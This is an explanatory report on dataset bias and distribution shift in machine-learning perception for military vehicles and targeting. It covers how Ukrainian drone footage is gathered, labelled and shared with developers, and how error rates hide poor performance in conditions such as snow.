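# Dataset bias and failure in military autonomous navigation and targeting

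## How learned perception guides military vehicles and weapons, and what bias means

Armed forces use machine learning to interpret what cameras, radars and other sensors record. In a ground vehicle or a drone, the software identifies tracks, ditches and obstacles so that the machine can steer itself. In targeting, it identifies vehicles, buildings and people that may be military targets. Engineers gather recorded examples, called training data, and run a procedure that adjusts the software until its output matches the answers people have attached to those examples, instead of writing rules for what a tank or a passable track looks like. The system's behavior in the field depends heavily on what the recordings contained and whether the answers were right. Dataset bias is a systematic difference between the training data and what the system meets in use, or a systematic error in the answers.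 It may cause a supply vehicle to drive into a ditch or a weapon to kill a civilian.

### From camera frame to steering, alert or attack

A camera looking along a dirt track into a village might record a pickup truck at the roadside and a man next to it carrying something long and thin. The computer receives each frame as a grid of numbers, a little over six million for an ordinary high-definition colour image. A detector, which is software that finds objects in an image, turns these numbers into a short list of objects, each with a box around it, a category such as "truck" or "person", and a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. Engineers set a threshold, say 0.6, and the software drops every entry that scores below it.

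A score of 0.9 for "person" measures how closely the pixels match the training examples of people. Developers have to check separately whether the score is calibrated, meaning that about nine in ten boxes scored 0.9 contain a person. The score also does not cover anything outside the categories, such as whether the person is a fighter. *Algorithmic Bias and the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, a 2018 primer for policymakers from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), gives an example of a user reading too much into such a number. A monitoring system reports how uncertain it is about someone's identity, and the user takes the figure for the probability that the person is a terrorist.

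In a self-driving ground vehicle, the detector's list goes to a planner. Typically, another trained network labels each pixel of the ground as track, vegetation, water and so on. The planner combines the list and these labels with distance measurements to map where the vehicle can go. The planner then picks a path around the truck that leaves some margin for the man, and a controller converts the first few metres of that path into a steering angle and a speed. This cycle repeats many times a minute. An operator on board or connected by radio can brake or take over if they are watching, any radio link holds and there is enough time.

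A decision-support system is software that proposes or assesses targets for a human who decides on the attack. Given the same frame, it produces an alert, such as a marker on a map, perhaps with a suggested priority. Nothing happens until a person acts on it. An analyst can go back to the raw video, ask for another pass or compare the alert with a report from the ground, and a commander can refuse the strike. All of this takes time, and speed is a large part of the system's appeal. Blanchard and Bruun (2024), in *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence*, a background paper for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), warn that faster decisions leave less opportunity to spot and correct a bias.

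An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Its software compares the detector's output with a target profile, the set of characteristics that marks something as a target, such as a pickup truck with a mounted gun. If they match, the weapon attacks. People decide beforehand which profile to load, which area and hours to allow, and whether to launch. A design may let an operator call off the weapon, but the attack does not require approval. SIPRI's *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, published in 2025, describes the risk from autonomous weapons as direct, because a false identification can kill at once, and the risk from decision support as indirect, because harm follows only if someone acts on the bad output. Having a person in between reduces the risk only to the extent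 that they check the output before acting.

### Training sets, test sets and false alarms

The detector in this example is trained by supervised learning, in which every training example comes with a label, such as a box marked "tank", that the model learns to reproduce. Colijn and Podar (2025), in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, describe the usual routine. Developers split their data at random into a training set, used to build the model, and a test set, held back to measure how well the model does on images not used in training. Comparing the detector's output with the test set's labels gives four counts. The numbers here are invented, for a test set of 1,000 images, 100 of which show a tank.

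| | Detector flags a tank | Detector flags nothing | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tank in the image | 90 correct alerts | 10 false negatives | 100 |
| No tank in the image | 45 false positives | 855 correct rejections | 900 |

A false positive flags something that is not a target, and a false negative misses something that is. This detector is right 945 times in 1,000, but 45 of its 135 alerts, or one in three, are false. That share also depends on how common tanks are. If the same detector, with the same error rates, runs over 10,000 frames of countryside of which again only 100 show a tank, it will produce 90 correct alerts and 495 false ones, so about 85 per cent of its alerts will be wrong.

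Engineers can reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. A lower threshold catches more tanks but raises more false alarms, and a higher one does the reverse, so whoever sets it has to judge which error is worse. A weapon that targets tanks may mistake a farmer on his tractor for one, while the deadly error for software that looks for civilians near an intended strike is failing to detect someone.

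When developers split recordings at random into training and test sets, both sets come from the same cameras, places and seasons, so a gap that runs through all the recordings does not lower the test score. UNIDIR gives the example of a self-driving vehicle whose data all come from one geographic setting or one kind of light. The vehicle works properly in those conditions, and the bias appears only when somebody drives it in others. *Known Unknowns* (Holland Michel, 2021), a later study for the same institute, explains that the data military systems collect in use have to match the data for which developers built and tested them, and that war makes this difficult in many ways. Some failures are therefore certain, but nobody can say in advance what they will be.

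### Two accounts of bias

So far "bias" has had a technical sense, but experts disagree on what the word means. Blanchard and Bruun distinguish two accounts. In the neutral account, a system is biased if its operation leans towards some characteristic, environment or behaviour. A self-driving car trained on data from London will perform better in London, which is fine if that is where it will drive. In the value-laden account, bias is bad by definition. A biased system treats certain groups unfairly, often by performing worse for people of a particular gender, age or ethnicity, and the cause is inequitable practices in society rather than an incidental technical error.

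*Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems* (Danks and London, 2017) makes the neutral account more precise by defining bias as deviation from a standard that must be specified. Danks and London imagine a car trained only on data from Pittsburgh. It may well have no statistical bias relative to traffic in Pittsburgh, but it is biased relative to traffic in the United States as a whole. Standards can also conflict. When a legally protected trait helps to predict something, developers must either use it and deviate from the legal standard or ignore it and deviate from the statistical one.

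Engineers and diplomats can misunderstand each other about bias in weapons, because to an engineer some bias is desirable. SIPRI gives the example of a weapon programmed to attack one type of enemy tank, which has a desirable bias towards that tank. In an example from Danks and London, a rule stops a weapon from firing near a protected historical site. This is also a bias, since it pulls the output away from what the algorithm would otherwise have produced. If a diplomat asks for weapons without bias and an engineer answers that some bias is wanted, the diplomat may take this as an excuse for discrimination. Conversely, an engineer who reports that the bias is gone may mean that average error no longer differs between desert and forest, when nobody has checked whether it differs between groups of people.

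A similar disagreement has arisen in Geneva, where states discuss autonomous weapons under a UN convention on conventional arms. Blanchard and Bruun report debates over whether bias is wanted or unwanted, intended or unintended, and cite statements by the United States, South Korea and Austria in March 2024. The InterAgency Institute's *Human control, bias and risk* (2025), which draws on transcripts of the 2025 sessions, identifies deadlocks over how to put all three concepts into practice. According to Blanchard and Bruun, the experts disagree because some mainly want reliable systems while others mainly want to prevent discrimination. The states that have raised the issue seem to them to share the second concern. Britain's defence ministry speaks of "discriminatory outcomes". The US Department of Defense has promised to "minimize unintended bias", wording that does not rule out intended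 bias.

Blanchard and Bruun drew on that shared concern to propose a definition that states might adopt. It describes bias in military AI as systemically skewed performance that leads to "unjustifiably different behaviours" depending on social characteristics such as race, gender and class, and that may perpetuate or worsen harmful or discriminatory outcomes. The word "unjustifiably" matters because the law of armed conflict itself requires attackers to treat combatants and civilians differently. SIPRI's 2025 wording describes a system "unintentionally inclined towards or against certain individuals or groups" in a way that is systemic and unfair. The word "unintentionally" excludes a system deliberately built to single out an ethnic group, even though such a system would be worse than any the definition covers.

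Both wordings suit a debate about the treatment of people, but neither covers a vehicle that learned on dry summer tracks and bogs down in spring mud, so the subject needs two terms. Dataset bias, as defined at the start, is the technical term. Unfair bias is performance that is systematically and unjustifiably worse for some groups of people. Dataset bias can cause unfair bias, as when incomplete training data make a decision-support system recognise light-skinned civilians more often than dark-skinned ones. Each can also occur without the other. The vehicle's failure in mud comes from dataset bias but does not disadvantage any particular group, while a programmer who hand-codes a rule classing every young man near a certain road as hostile produces unfair bias without any training data.

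### Where bias comes from

Blanchard and Bruun find three main sources of bias: society, development and use. They regard society as the ultimate source, since existing inequalities influence whom and what people record. For instance, a data set may treat Western church architecture as the model for every civilian building that the law protects. They add that even representative data can be skewed. Their example is a data set that correctly represents where forces have targeted terrorist cells, in a region where certain places had always been under more surveillance. Such data may be less accurate than they look, however, because they record where soldiers searched, and there may have been cells elsewhere too. Deleting ethnicity or religion from the records does not solve the problem, because the software can pick up correlated patterns that developers are unlikely to notice. This gives some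 support to Bruun and Bo's (2025) claim, in *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI*, that bias will appear in subtler ways than policy debates suggest.

Development covers the choices people make when they label and clean data, design the algorithm and decide what counts as success. In a targeting system, the most troubling case is the use of proxies, which are indirect measures of something that can't be measured directly. Developers who use age, gender or race as a proxy for combatant status build an assumption about people into the system before it runs.

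Bias in use arises after deployment. A threat-perception tool trained on data from the countryside may be inaccurate in a city. It can also become inaccurate during a long war as its training data become outdated, and Colijn and Podar give changes in military uniform as an example. A system that keeps learning from its users may also adopt their preferences.

Whether a failure arises from development or use can depend on where the makers meant the system to operate. If a car intended for American roads fails in Britain, where people drive on the left, Danks and London attribute the failure to the transfer. If its makers had intended it for the whole world, the same failure would be a fault in the training data. For weapons, this distinction affects who is responsible for a failure. UNIDIR describes an autonomous weapon that is effective on open terrain but behaves quite differently in a densely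 populated city, and holds that commanders should know the intended context and keep to it. UNIDIR also notes in the same primer that a difference in soil composition alone could degrade a system's perception. Soil differences are hard to trace to society, so the scheme of three sources probably fits unfair bias better than dataset bias.

### Random error, deception and automation bias

Many wrong outputs have causes other than dataset bias. In its 2022 guidance on AI, NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes bias, which distorts results systematically, from random error, which can distort any one result but balances out on average. Suppose a rangefinder's readings scatter by about 10 metres around the true distance. Averaging 100 independent readings cuts the typical error to about 1 metre. If the instrument also reads 5 metres too long every time, averaging does not remove those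 5 metres. Likewise, a detector that misses a truck in one frame because of sensor noise and finds it in the next has made a random error. If it repeatedly misses white trucks because all the trucks in its training data were green, it has a dataset bias, and more frames will not correct it.

Deception differs from dataset bias in that an enemy causes the error on purpose. An enemy who sets up an inflatable tank in a field can cause a false positive even where the training data match the ordinary battlefield well. In practice the two overlap, since a clever opponent will look for whatever the training data left out.

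Automation bias is a person's tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence. An analyst who can see on the video that the "missile launcher" is a bus but approves the alert anyway shows automation bias, whatever caused the false alert. Diplomats have begun to list it separately from other kinds of bias. Peru's delegate backs provisions in the draft text on "unintentional bias and the automation bias" in an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) session of 31 August to 4 September.

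## How the training data are collected and labelled

Drone crews usually film to find a target, correct artillery fire or steer into a vehicle, not to train software. A recording becomes training data only if it reaches the ground and people store it, select it and label what it shows. Some footage is lost at every step, and some kinds are lost far more often than others. Ukraine is the best documented case. Its forces have filmed the war with Russia from the air since 2022, and in 2026 its government began letting companies train their own models on the footage.

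OCHI is a non-profit Ukrainian system that gathers live video from drone crews. Delta is the armed forces' battle-management system, which puts enemy positions and other reports on a shared digital map. It runs in the cloud, according to *Ukraine showcases battlefield technology at NATO Edge 24* (2024), a notice from NATO's communications agency (NCIA). Avengers is the defence ministry's AI project within Delta, and Avengers Labs is the platform where the ministry lets outside developers use its data.

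### Recording and transmission

CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a Washington think tank study that draws on dozens of interviews, describes the start of the Avengers project. In 2022, a team of volunteers collected footage from fixed cameras along major roads, labelled it and trained models to recognise moving Russian equipment. The footage and models lost much of their value when Russian forces retreated from northern Ukraine and their vehicles no longer moved freely along the roads. The team then turned to drone video, in which the same tank could appear at any angle, size and resolution.

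More than 9,000 Ukrainian drones are in the air collecting footage, according to Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day* (2026). They range from high-altitude reconnaissance aircraft to small commercial quadcopters that fly low. The UK government's press release *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning technology* mentions thousands of daylight cameras and infrared sensors. A daylight camera records colour and texture but little at night, when an infrared sensor can still pick out a warm engine, though it loses paint and most markings.

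Drones fly where someone expects to find the enemy. CSIS describes a Ukrainian program called Griselda that extracts sightings and other clues from chat messages and intercepted calls and puts them on the Delta map, so that operators can send drones to check. Crews with limited battery life presumably spend it over treelines, trenches and supply routes near the front, so the archives probably contain little footage of a street market or a harvest thirty kilometres behind the front. The records of terrorist cells in Blanchard and Bruun's example have the same flaw.

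A strike drone broadcasts its video by radio to the pilot. Kramer reports in *Ukraine to make drone videos available for training AI models* (New York Times, March 2026) that about nine in ten strikes with exploding drones fail because jammers block the signal or the target is out of range. He does not discuss what happens to the recordings, but some of it can be inferred. The drone blows up or crashes with any memory card it carries, so the copy received on the ground is normally the only one. If a jammer cuts the link 200 metres from a truck, the recording ends there. Soldiers carry jammers or mount them on cars, so the archives should hold fewer close views of vehicles with jammers than of vehicles without them.

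Armies most want autonomy against vehicles protected by jammers. CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raises the success rate of strikes from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent by removing the need for constant manual control and a stable link. It is harder to say how much the missing footage of these vehicles matters. Jamming disrupts the radio signal but doesn't change the scene, so software on board the drone still gets a clean picture. Reconnaissance drones may film the same vehicles from farther away, and drones that trail a fibre-optic cable can film them close up. The missing footage matters only to the extent that jammed targets look or behave differently from other targets, as a truck with a row of antennas on its roof probably does.

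### Storage and selection

OCHI's developers built it in 2022 so that commanders could watch the feeds from all nearby crews on one screen. They began to store the video only after realising its value as a record of the war, so the earliest feeds were presumably lost. By December 2024, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, OCHI had collected two million hours of footage, or 228 years, from more than 15,000 crews, and was adding five or six terabytes a day. Its founder, Oleksandr Dmitriev, called the footage "food for the AI". *Ukraine is now the world's AI war lab* (Ritters, 2026) gives the same figures, in hours and years, for the portal that the Ukrainian government opened in March 2026. Because the figures match exactly, Ritters has probably conflated two separate archives.

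Delta receives tens of terabytes a day, CSIS reports, but that total includes photographs, sound and text. Developers told Euromaidan Press that the data are often scattered across databases and units, and that their quality varies greatly. Russia has had more trouble storing data. Kateryna Stepanenko of the Institute for the Study of War told the same outlet that Russian forces had relied heavily on Western servers, which hampered their efforts to save footage from every drone.

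Nobody can watch all the footage, so software and people choose what to prioritize. Delta's streaming service, VEZHA, ranks live feeds by the number and intensity of the events in them, such as combat or large troop movements, and gives low priority to reconnaissance flights over relatively empty fields. Operators log what they find in the busier feeds, attach screenshots and link each event to the map. CSIS does not say that anyone deletes the low-priority footage, but a tank logged with a time, a place and a screenshot is much easier to find and label two years later than an hour of video of empty fields. Strikes and sightings therefore very likely make up a far larger share of the training data than of the flight time.

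That skew matters because a detector also needs images without targets. It learns what a tank looks like partly by contrast with barns, haystacks, tractors and bare ground, and anything missing from those images may cause false alarms later. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* describes the new material added to the archive as data with "practical value in combat conditions", which suggests that images without targets, such as empty fields, are not a priority.

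VEZHA's team runs automated analysis on stored video only for the hardest cases, such as low-resolution or high-altitude footage, because people can easily make out objects in clear video from a low-flying quadcopter. If later training uses that analysis, it would include some of the poor images that a collection of memorable strikes would leave out.

Developers then narrow the data further. According to UNIAN, a Ukrainian news agency relaying a New York Times report of November 2026, training begins with a decision about what the drone is to destroy, and the developer then assembles thousands or tens of thousands of images of that kind of target. CSIS found that some firms instead train small models on footage from their own battlefield operations or from social media. One of them, ZIR, sells a targeting module trained on open-source data. Military units have an obvious reason to post their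 hits and not their misses, so social media footage has probably been filtered even more strictly than the ministry's.

### Labelling

A labeller goes through frames, draws a box around each object and picks a category for it from a list. In 2022 the Avengers team looked for a commercial product that could analyse drone footage and classify Russian equipment, but found none. It had to build its own models to help analysts with the annotation, and those models also needed labelled data. The ministry did not have enough staff, so volunteers and private companies did much of the work.

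Labelling varies between groups. One group may draw a box around a partly hidden gun while another skips it, or two groups may disagree on whether a vehicle is a "truck" or an "armoured vehicle". To limit this variation, the team wrote labelling standards that cover resolution, season, metadata and, in CSIS's words, "other relevant factors". CSIS calls the result a "universal military data set", large enough for developers to filter into smaller sets for particular uses.

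The team also assembled a validation set that does not overlap with the training data. For a model meant to find a certain Russian tank, the validation images show that tank in different colours, under camouflage, in bushes and behind an anti-drone net. This is a better test than the random split described earlier because the team considered how the tank may differ in the field, but it covers only the variations they knew about.

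An AI developer with Ukraine's National Guard who goes by "Walrus" told Euromaidan Press that labelling and cleaning data, along with training, are always the most expensive and time-consuming parts of the work. He said the quality of the data and labels matters far more than the quality of the model.

No labelling standard can remove the limitation that the labeller sees only the video. Both armies deploy inflatable tanks and false artillery positions, and if the labeller mistakes an inflatable tank for a real one, it enters the training data marked "tank". The software will then learn to identify such decoys as tanks, and a test on similarly labelled images will count those identifications as correct. The category "infantry" is more troubling, because CSIS's account of the labelling guidelines does not mention a rule for telling a soldier from a civilian. From a few hundred metres up, the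 labeller may have little to go on except where the person is and what the crew assumed, and to that extent "infantry" is a proxy label for combatant status.

Labelling is much faster when software suggests boxes and a person corrects them than when the person starts from a blank frame, but the person may overlook objects the software missed. Labellers tired from long hours probably correct wrong boxes more often than they add missing ones, because nothing on the screen marks a missed object. The next model then trains on data in which those objects count as background.

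The ministry often cites a figure that software trained on the Avengers data detects 70 per cent of all enemy targets in real time, across more than 100,000 drone video streams a month. The announcement does not explain how the ministry counted the 30 per cent that the software missed. If it counted only targets that human observers had logged, the figure leaves out any that neither people nor software noticed.

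The US government buys labelling as a service. In 2025, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite and aerial imagery, awarded the Virginia company Enabled Intelligence a contract worth up to $708 million over seven years. DefenseScoop's *Data from ‘half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage’* (2026) describes the work as labelling data to train computer vision for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, and calls it foundational to the agency's part of Maven, the US military programme for automatically finding objects in imagery.

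### Five million frames, images or videos

Accounts of Avengers Labs give the figure of five million, but differ on whether it refers to frames or videos. The ministry's announcement describes an annotated dataset of 5 million frames. The Jerusalem Post refers to battlefield images, which means the same thing because a frame is a single still image from a video. UNIAN, retelling a New York Times story, reports more than five million videos, many of them raw and thousands of them labelled. Fakti.bg, a Bulgarian site, retells the same story but refers to frames. Ukraina.ru's *Шесть миллионов кадров* (2026) ("Six Million Frames"), from a Russian state outlet, gives both five and six million.

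This report uses the ministry's figure of about 5 million labelled frames because the ministry owns the data. The ministry may well also hold millions of raw videos, since Delta would accumulate 5 million in a little over four years at 100,000 streams a month. UNIAN's figure of thousands of labelled videos is consistent with the ministry's count, because 5,000 clips with 1,000 labelled frames each make 5 million, but this explanation is an inference that neither source offers.

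Video at 30 frames a second produces 108,000 frames an hour, so 5 million consecutive frames would cover about 46 hours. If labellers took only one frame per second, the same number would cover roughly 1,400 hours, less than a thousandth of the footage that OCHI held in 2024.

Frames from one flight also resemble each other. In March 2026 the defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, described the data as millions of annotated images from tens of thousands of combat flights (The Decoder, *Ukraine opens its battlefield data to allies to train AI models*). Five million images from 50,000 flights, for example, would average 100 per flight, and a detector learns much less from 100 views of one tank on one afternoon than from views of 100 different tanks. The number of flights is therefore a better guide to the variety in the data than the number of frames. If developers assign frames to the training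 and test sets at random, almost identical pictures end up in both, and the test score comes out too high. They can avoid this by keeping all the frames from a flight in the same set.

### Release to developers

Fedorov announced on 12 March 2026 that Ukraine was opening its battlefield data to allies for training drone software (Reuters, *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models*, 2026). The terms reported then have largely stayed the same. Companies may train models on the videos but not take possession of them, Kramer writes, and an innovation centre within the ministry manages the data.

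The ministry announced access for Ukrainian companies in a release that the defence publisher Janes dates to 10 August. Applicants must have no owners or managers with ties to Russia, no business there, no sanctions against them and no operations in occupied territory. Britain became the first foreign partner on 24 August through an agreement signed in Kyiv. The agreement, which the UK government published as a *Joint Declaration of Intent*, includes safeguards on data and intellectual property but creates no legally binding obligations.

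A month later the British defence ministry invited up to a dozen companies to propose uses for the platform, especially technology that works when communications fail or satellite navigation is unavailable. Livingstone (2026) adds in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* that Ukraine anonymises the data, delays their release to protect personnel still fighting, and prevents companies from downloading them. By November, according to UNIAN, about 30 Ukrainian companies were using the platform. Foreign companies pay nothing but must give the Ukrainian army licences for any software they develop. Ukraina.ru reports that Denmark has also joined, but this needs confirmation from a better source.

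Companies train their models on the data inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment hosted, according to UNIAN, on a cloud service outside Ukraine. There, a company also checks how often its model raises false alarms or misses targets. Once the results are good enough, the company can load the model onto the fire-control computer of an aerial, ground or naval drone. A menu entry on the platform, such as "tanks", then also appears on the weapon's menu. A soldier selects it and launches the drone, which searches for a target on its own. Most AI drones in use still require a pilot to confirm the target before the strike.

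According to CSIS, a drone manufacturer can ask for footage that matches its product's flight altitude, camera type or resolution. This removes one common mismatch but leaves less data. Five million frames spread evenly over five types of target, two kinds of camera and four seasons would leave 125,000 frames per combination, or about 1,250 flights at 100 frames each. The real distribution is surely uneven, and some combinations may have hardly any frames.

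The sandbox protects soldiers and military secrets, but it probably makes some errors harder to find. Engineers who can browse their training images sometimes notice that a label is wrong, or that every picture of a certain launcher comes from the same snowy field. Companies on Avengers Labs have no direct access to the videos, so they depend on the ministry's staff to notice these problems. Anonymisation may also hide errors, because if it removes the place and date of each flight, a developer cannot check whether a model trained in one region works in another. Because of the delay, developers receive images of new equipment and camouflage late.

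One executive told the New York Times that his company's model had produced less than 5 per cent false responses during training. The ministry's 70 per cent detection rate comes from live drone streams. The two figures are not directly comparable because they concern different systems and different measures, but they illustrate that a score from inside the sandbox is weak evidence of performance outside it.

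Ukraine runs a second environment for developers called Brave1 Dataroom, which the ministry and other Ukrainian bodies created with the US company Palantir. It focuses on visual and thermal images of aerial targets, especially the Shahed attack drones that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities. More than 100 companies have access, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*.

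### Commercial and Russian archives

Developers can also buy footage of the war in Ukraine. In June 2026 Enabled Intelligence, the company with the American labelling contract, announced a collection of more than 500,000 hours of Ukrainian drone video, ready for training. The collection is open to approved users in the United States, Ukraine and NATO countries, and its labels cover aerial objects, vehicle types and activity on the ground. The company's chief executive, Peter Kant, told DefenseScoop that buyers get "every weather condition, every terrain type".

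That claim comes from a salesman, and a buyer would struggle to check it because Kant did not disclose where the footage came from. Without knowing the source, nobody can tell whether the crews were flying reconnaissance or strikes, on which part of the front, or who decided what to keep. At 30 frames a second, half a million hours of footage contain 54 billion frames, far more than people could label by hand, so the company must have labelled only a sample, relied heavily on software, or both. DefenseScoop reports that the company has validated the labels but does not describe how.

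Russia's defence ministry has built its own service, as Militarnyi's *Russia Gives Drone Developers Access to a Large Video Dataset* (2026) reported in October. More than 40 organisations have connected to it. Its footage documents the results of operations by small strike drones, along with the use of multicopters and fixed-wing aircraft, so the preference for strikes over uneventful flights is explicit in the official description. The ministry has also issued a standard classifier, apparently a common list of categories, so that developers all sort the material the same way. Developers upload their results, and the service checks that they are complete and in the right format. Those checks would not catch a correctly formatted file in which every tank was labelled as a truck.

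### Recordings for ground vehicles

Drone footage is of little use for training a vehicle to drive itself. From above, a flooded rut and a shallow puddle look much the same, and a ditch behind tall grass may not show up at all. Samuel Bendett of the Center for a New American Security told Reuters that machines have to learn "what is or isn't a road, or a natural obstacle, or an ambush". Ukraine's archives have so far mostly supported aerial systems. CSIS found that Ukrainian companies had largely not explored autonomous ground navigation, and human operators remotely steered the ground robots in the all-robot attack near Lyptsi in December 2024.

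Developers of ground vehicles therefore collect their own recordings. Typically a person drives a vehicle fitted with cameras and a laser scanner across fields and forest tracks. The scanner measures the distance to surrounding surfaces many thousands of times a second. Motion sensors record jolts and tilts, and the computer logs the position of the steering wheel and pedals. Every reading gets a time stamp so engineers can later match a picture of a muddy patch with what the wheels did when they reached it.

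The labels come from two sources. People can mark every pixel in the images as grass, mud, water, bush and so on, which takes much longer than drawing boxes because vegetation has no clean edges. Engineers can also use the vehicle's recorded motion. If the vehicle shook violently on a patch of ground, they mark that patch as rough in the pictures taken a few seconds earlier. This method costs almost nothing per kilometre, but it labels only the ground that the vehicle crossed. Sensible drivers steer around bogs, so the bogs get no labels and the recordings contain very few examples of a vehicle getting stuck.

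### Targets that cameras cannot reach, and synthetic data

Some targets hardly appear in any archive, and a new weapon has no footage at all when it is first used. The Ukrainian company behind Zvook, a network of microphones that recognises drones and missiles by their sound, needs about a week to collect enough recordings of a new type, CSIS reports. Footage is harder to collect, because a camera has to be pointed at the right place, while a microphone can pick up whatever flies over it. Other systems, such as long-range air defences, are rarely filmed because they are few in number, stay far behind the front and spend much of their time under cover. The shortage is greatest for an army at peace, which cannot send drones over a potential enemy's tanks every day. Western developers have instead worked with satellite images, terrain footage and mock-up targets, according to Euromaidan Press.

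Developers fill some of these gaps with synthetic data, which are artificially generated images or sensor readings. In the most common method, an artist builds a three-dimensional model of a vehicle from photographs, drawings or parade footage. A program places the model in a virtual landscape, sets the season, the height of the sun and the position of the camera, and renders the image. By changing these settings, it can produce thousands of views overnight. Because the program determines which pixels belong to the vehicle, it can label them exactly without manual work.

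Simulating other sensors requires more physics. For a thermal image, the developer has to specify how warm each surface is, including the engine cover, the exhaust and tracks that have just been moving, and how these surfaces cool after the crew switches off the engine. For radar, the program calculates how waves bounce off the vehicle's plates and corners and return to the antenna. A small error in a corner's shape can change the radar image considerably.

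Developers can create training images more quickly by cutting a tank out of a real photograph and pasting it into pictures of other landscapes, although the pasted edges and shadows may look wrong. Another quicker method is to use an image generator, a model that makes pictures from written descriptions, to turn a summer scene into a winter one or to invent a new scene. Because the generator learned from existing pictures, its images of vehicles that few people have photographed tend to look plausible but get details wrong, such as the number of wheels.

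Whichever method they use to generate synthetic images, developers decide in advance how the target can vary, so the images contain only the variations they thought of. A vehicle whose crew has welded a cage of scrap metal over the turret or hung carpets on the sides will not match a model built from parade footage. Developers need to test whether synthetic images improve a detector in the field. Britain and Ukraine have listed synthetic data among the research themes of their partnership.

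## When the battlefield differs from the training data

A detector trained on Ukraine's archive has learned from images taken by certain cameras, at certain heights, over one country's fields, during a few years of one war. Distribution shift is a change, between training and use, in the kinds of input a system receives or how often it receives them. It can cause errors even if every label is correct and the enemy isn't trying to deceive the system, and a change of season may be enough to cause them.

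Familiar objects can look different, as when snow settles on a tank or a new drone carries a different camera. A new location can bring buildings, vehicles and habits that the training data never contained. The frequency of objects can also change, even when they look the same. Tanks may make up half the vehicles in the training data but one in a hundred on the road below the drone. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists "covariate shift" and "domain shift" among engineers' names for the general problem, and gives changes in lighting and weather as the causes for self-driving cars.

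### How an average hides a bad condition

A detector has a different error rate in each condition, and its overall error rate is a weighted average of these:

expected error = sum over all conditions of (how often the condition occurs × the error rate in that condition)

A hypothetical detector gets 5 per cent of cases wrong in clear weather and 70 per cent wrong in snow. If snow makes up 5 per cent of the test images, the expected error is 0.95 × 5 + 0.05 × 70, or 8.25 per cent, which looks respectable. In a January campaign where snow makes up 70 per cent of cases, it is 0.30 × 5 + 0.70 × 70, or 50.5 per cent. The software and its error rate in each kind of weather are the same in both calculations, and the expected error rises only because snow is more common.

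Developers who rely on the average can also choose the wrong repair. Cutting the clear-weather error from 5 to 3 per cent lowers the average test error from 8.25 to 6.35 per cent, while halving the error in snow, from 70 to 35 per cent, lowers it only to 6.5 per cent. In the January campaign, however, the first repair leaves the error at 49.9 per cent and the second reduces it to 26 per cent.

Reporting the error for each condition separately avoids this, but test sets contain few images of rare conditions. If 5 per cent of 1,000 test images show snow, the detector is tested on only 50 snowy images. If it gets 35 of them wrong, its true error rate in snow could plausibly be anywhere from 56 to 81 per cent. If the recordings contain no snow, the snow term drops out of the sum and the measured error is 5 per cent.

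### Changes of angle, sensor and weather

The best-known military case is a US Air Force test that Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior intelligence officer, disclosed in December 2021. According to Defense One's article *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, an experimental target-recognition program first used data from a sensor that viewed one surface-to-surface missile at an angle. It then received data from another sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said the program was accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time" on the new data, and he blamed the training data rather than the algorithm.

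That is a general's recollection of one test, without a sample size or a definition of accuracy. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles also changed together, so his account doesn't show which change reduced accuracy. The angle is a plausible cause, because a missile launcher seen from the side has a tube, a cab and a row of wheels, while from above it is close to a rectangle.

To separate such causes, an experimenter has to change one factor and hold the others constant. *Neural Rendering for Sensor Adaptation in 3D Object Detection* (2025) does this for cars by simulating a vehicle that carries two sets of cameras at once, one placed as on a sport utility vehicle and the other as on a subcompact. Both sets recorded the same traffic in the same weather, so any difference in accuracy has to come from camera position. The Air Force could have done something similar by flying both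 of its sensors over the same missiles.

*Multiple Distribution Shift* (Ngu, Taparia and colleagues, 2025) applied this approach to weather. The team included researchers from the US Department of Defense and the military academy at West Point. They used a drone simulator to take pictures looking straight down on a city, and labelled pedestrians, vehicles, nature and construction. They made six training sets of 1,000 images each, one without weather effects and one each dominated by rain, snow, fog, dust and falling maple leaves. They then trained the same type of detector separately on each set.

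Each detector was tested on 100 new images of the weather it had trained on, and then on three sets of 1,000 images in which several effects could be strong at once. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of the detector's boxes that are right) and recall (the share of real objects it finds). A perfect detector scores 1.

| Training weather | Same weather | Mixed set 1 | Mixed set 2 | Mixed set 3 |
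| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No effects | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| Snow | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| Rain | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| Dust | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| Fog | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| Maple leaves | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

The detector trained without weather effects found 62 per cent of the objects in images like those it was trained on, and 75 per cent of the boxes it drew were correct. On the hardest mixed set, it found 14 per cent of the objects, and 16 per cent of its boxes were correct.

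The five other detectors did about equally well on the first mixed set, which is surprising because training on maple leaves would not be expected to prepare a detector for fog. Jatho and Kroll (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence*, an essay for the US Naval Institute, had warned that a model trained on one kind of image distortion can match or beat people on that distortion without improving on any other. The detectors probably did well because each of their five training sets had one strong effect and the others set to low values, so every detector except the first had probably seen at least a little of everything. If so, even slight exposure to bad weather helps a good deal, but it was not enough on the second mixed set, where the best score was 0.32.

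These are small sets of simulated images, and they simulate the weather but not how crews respond to it. In a real winter, crews paint their vehicles white and park them under cover.

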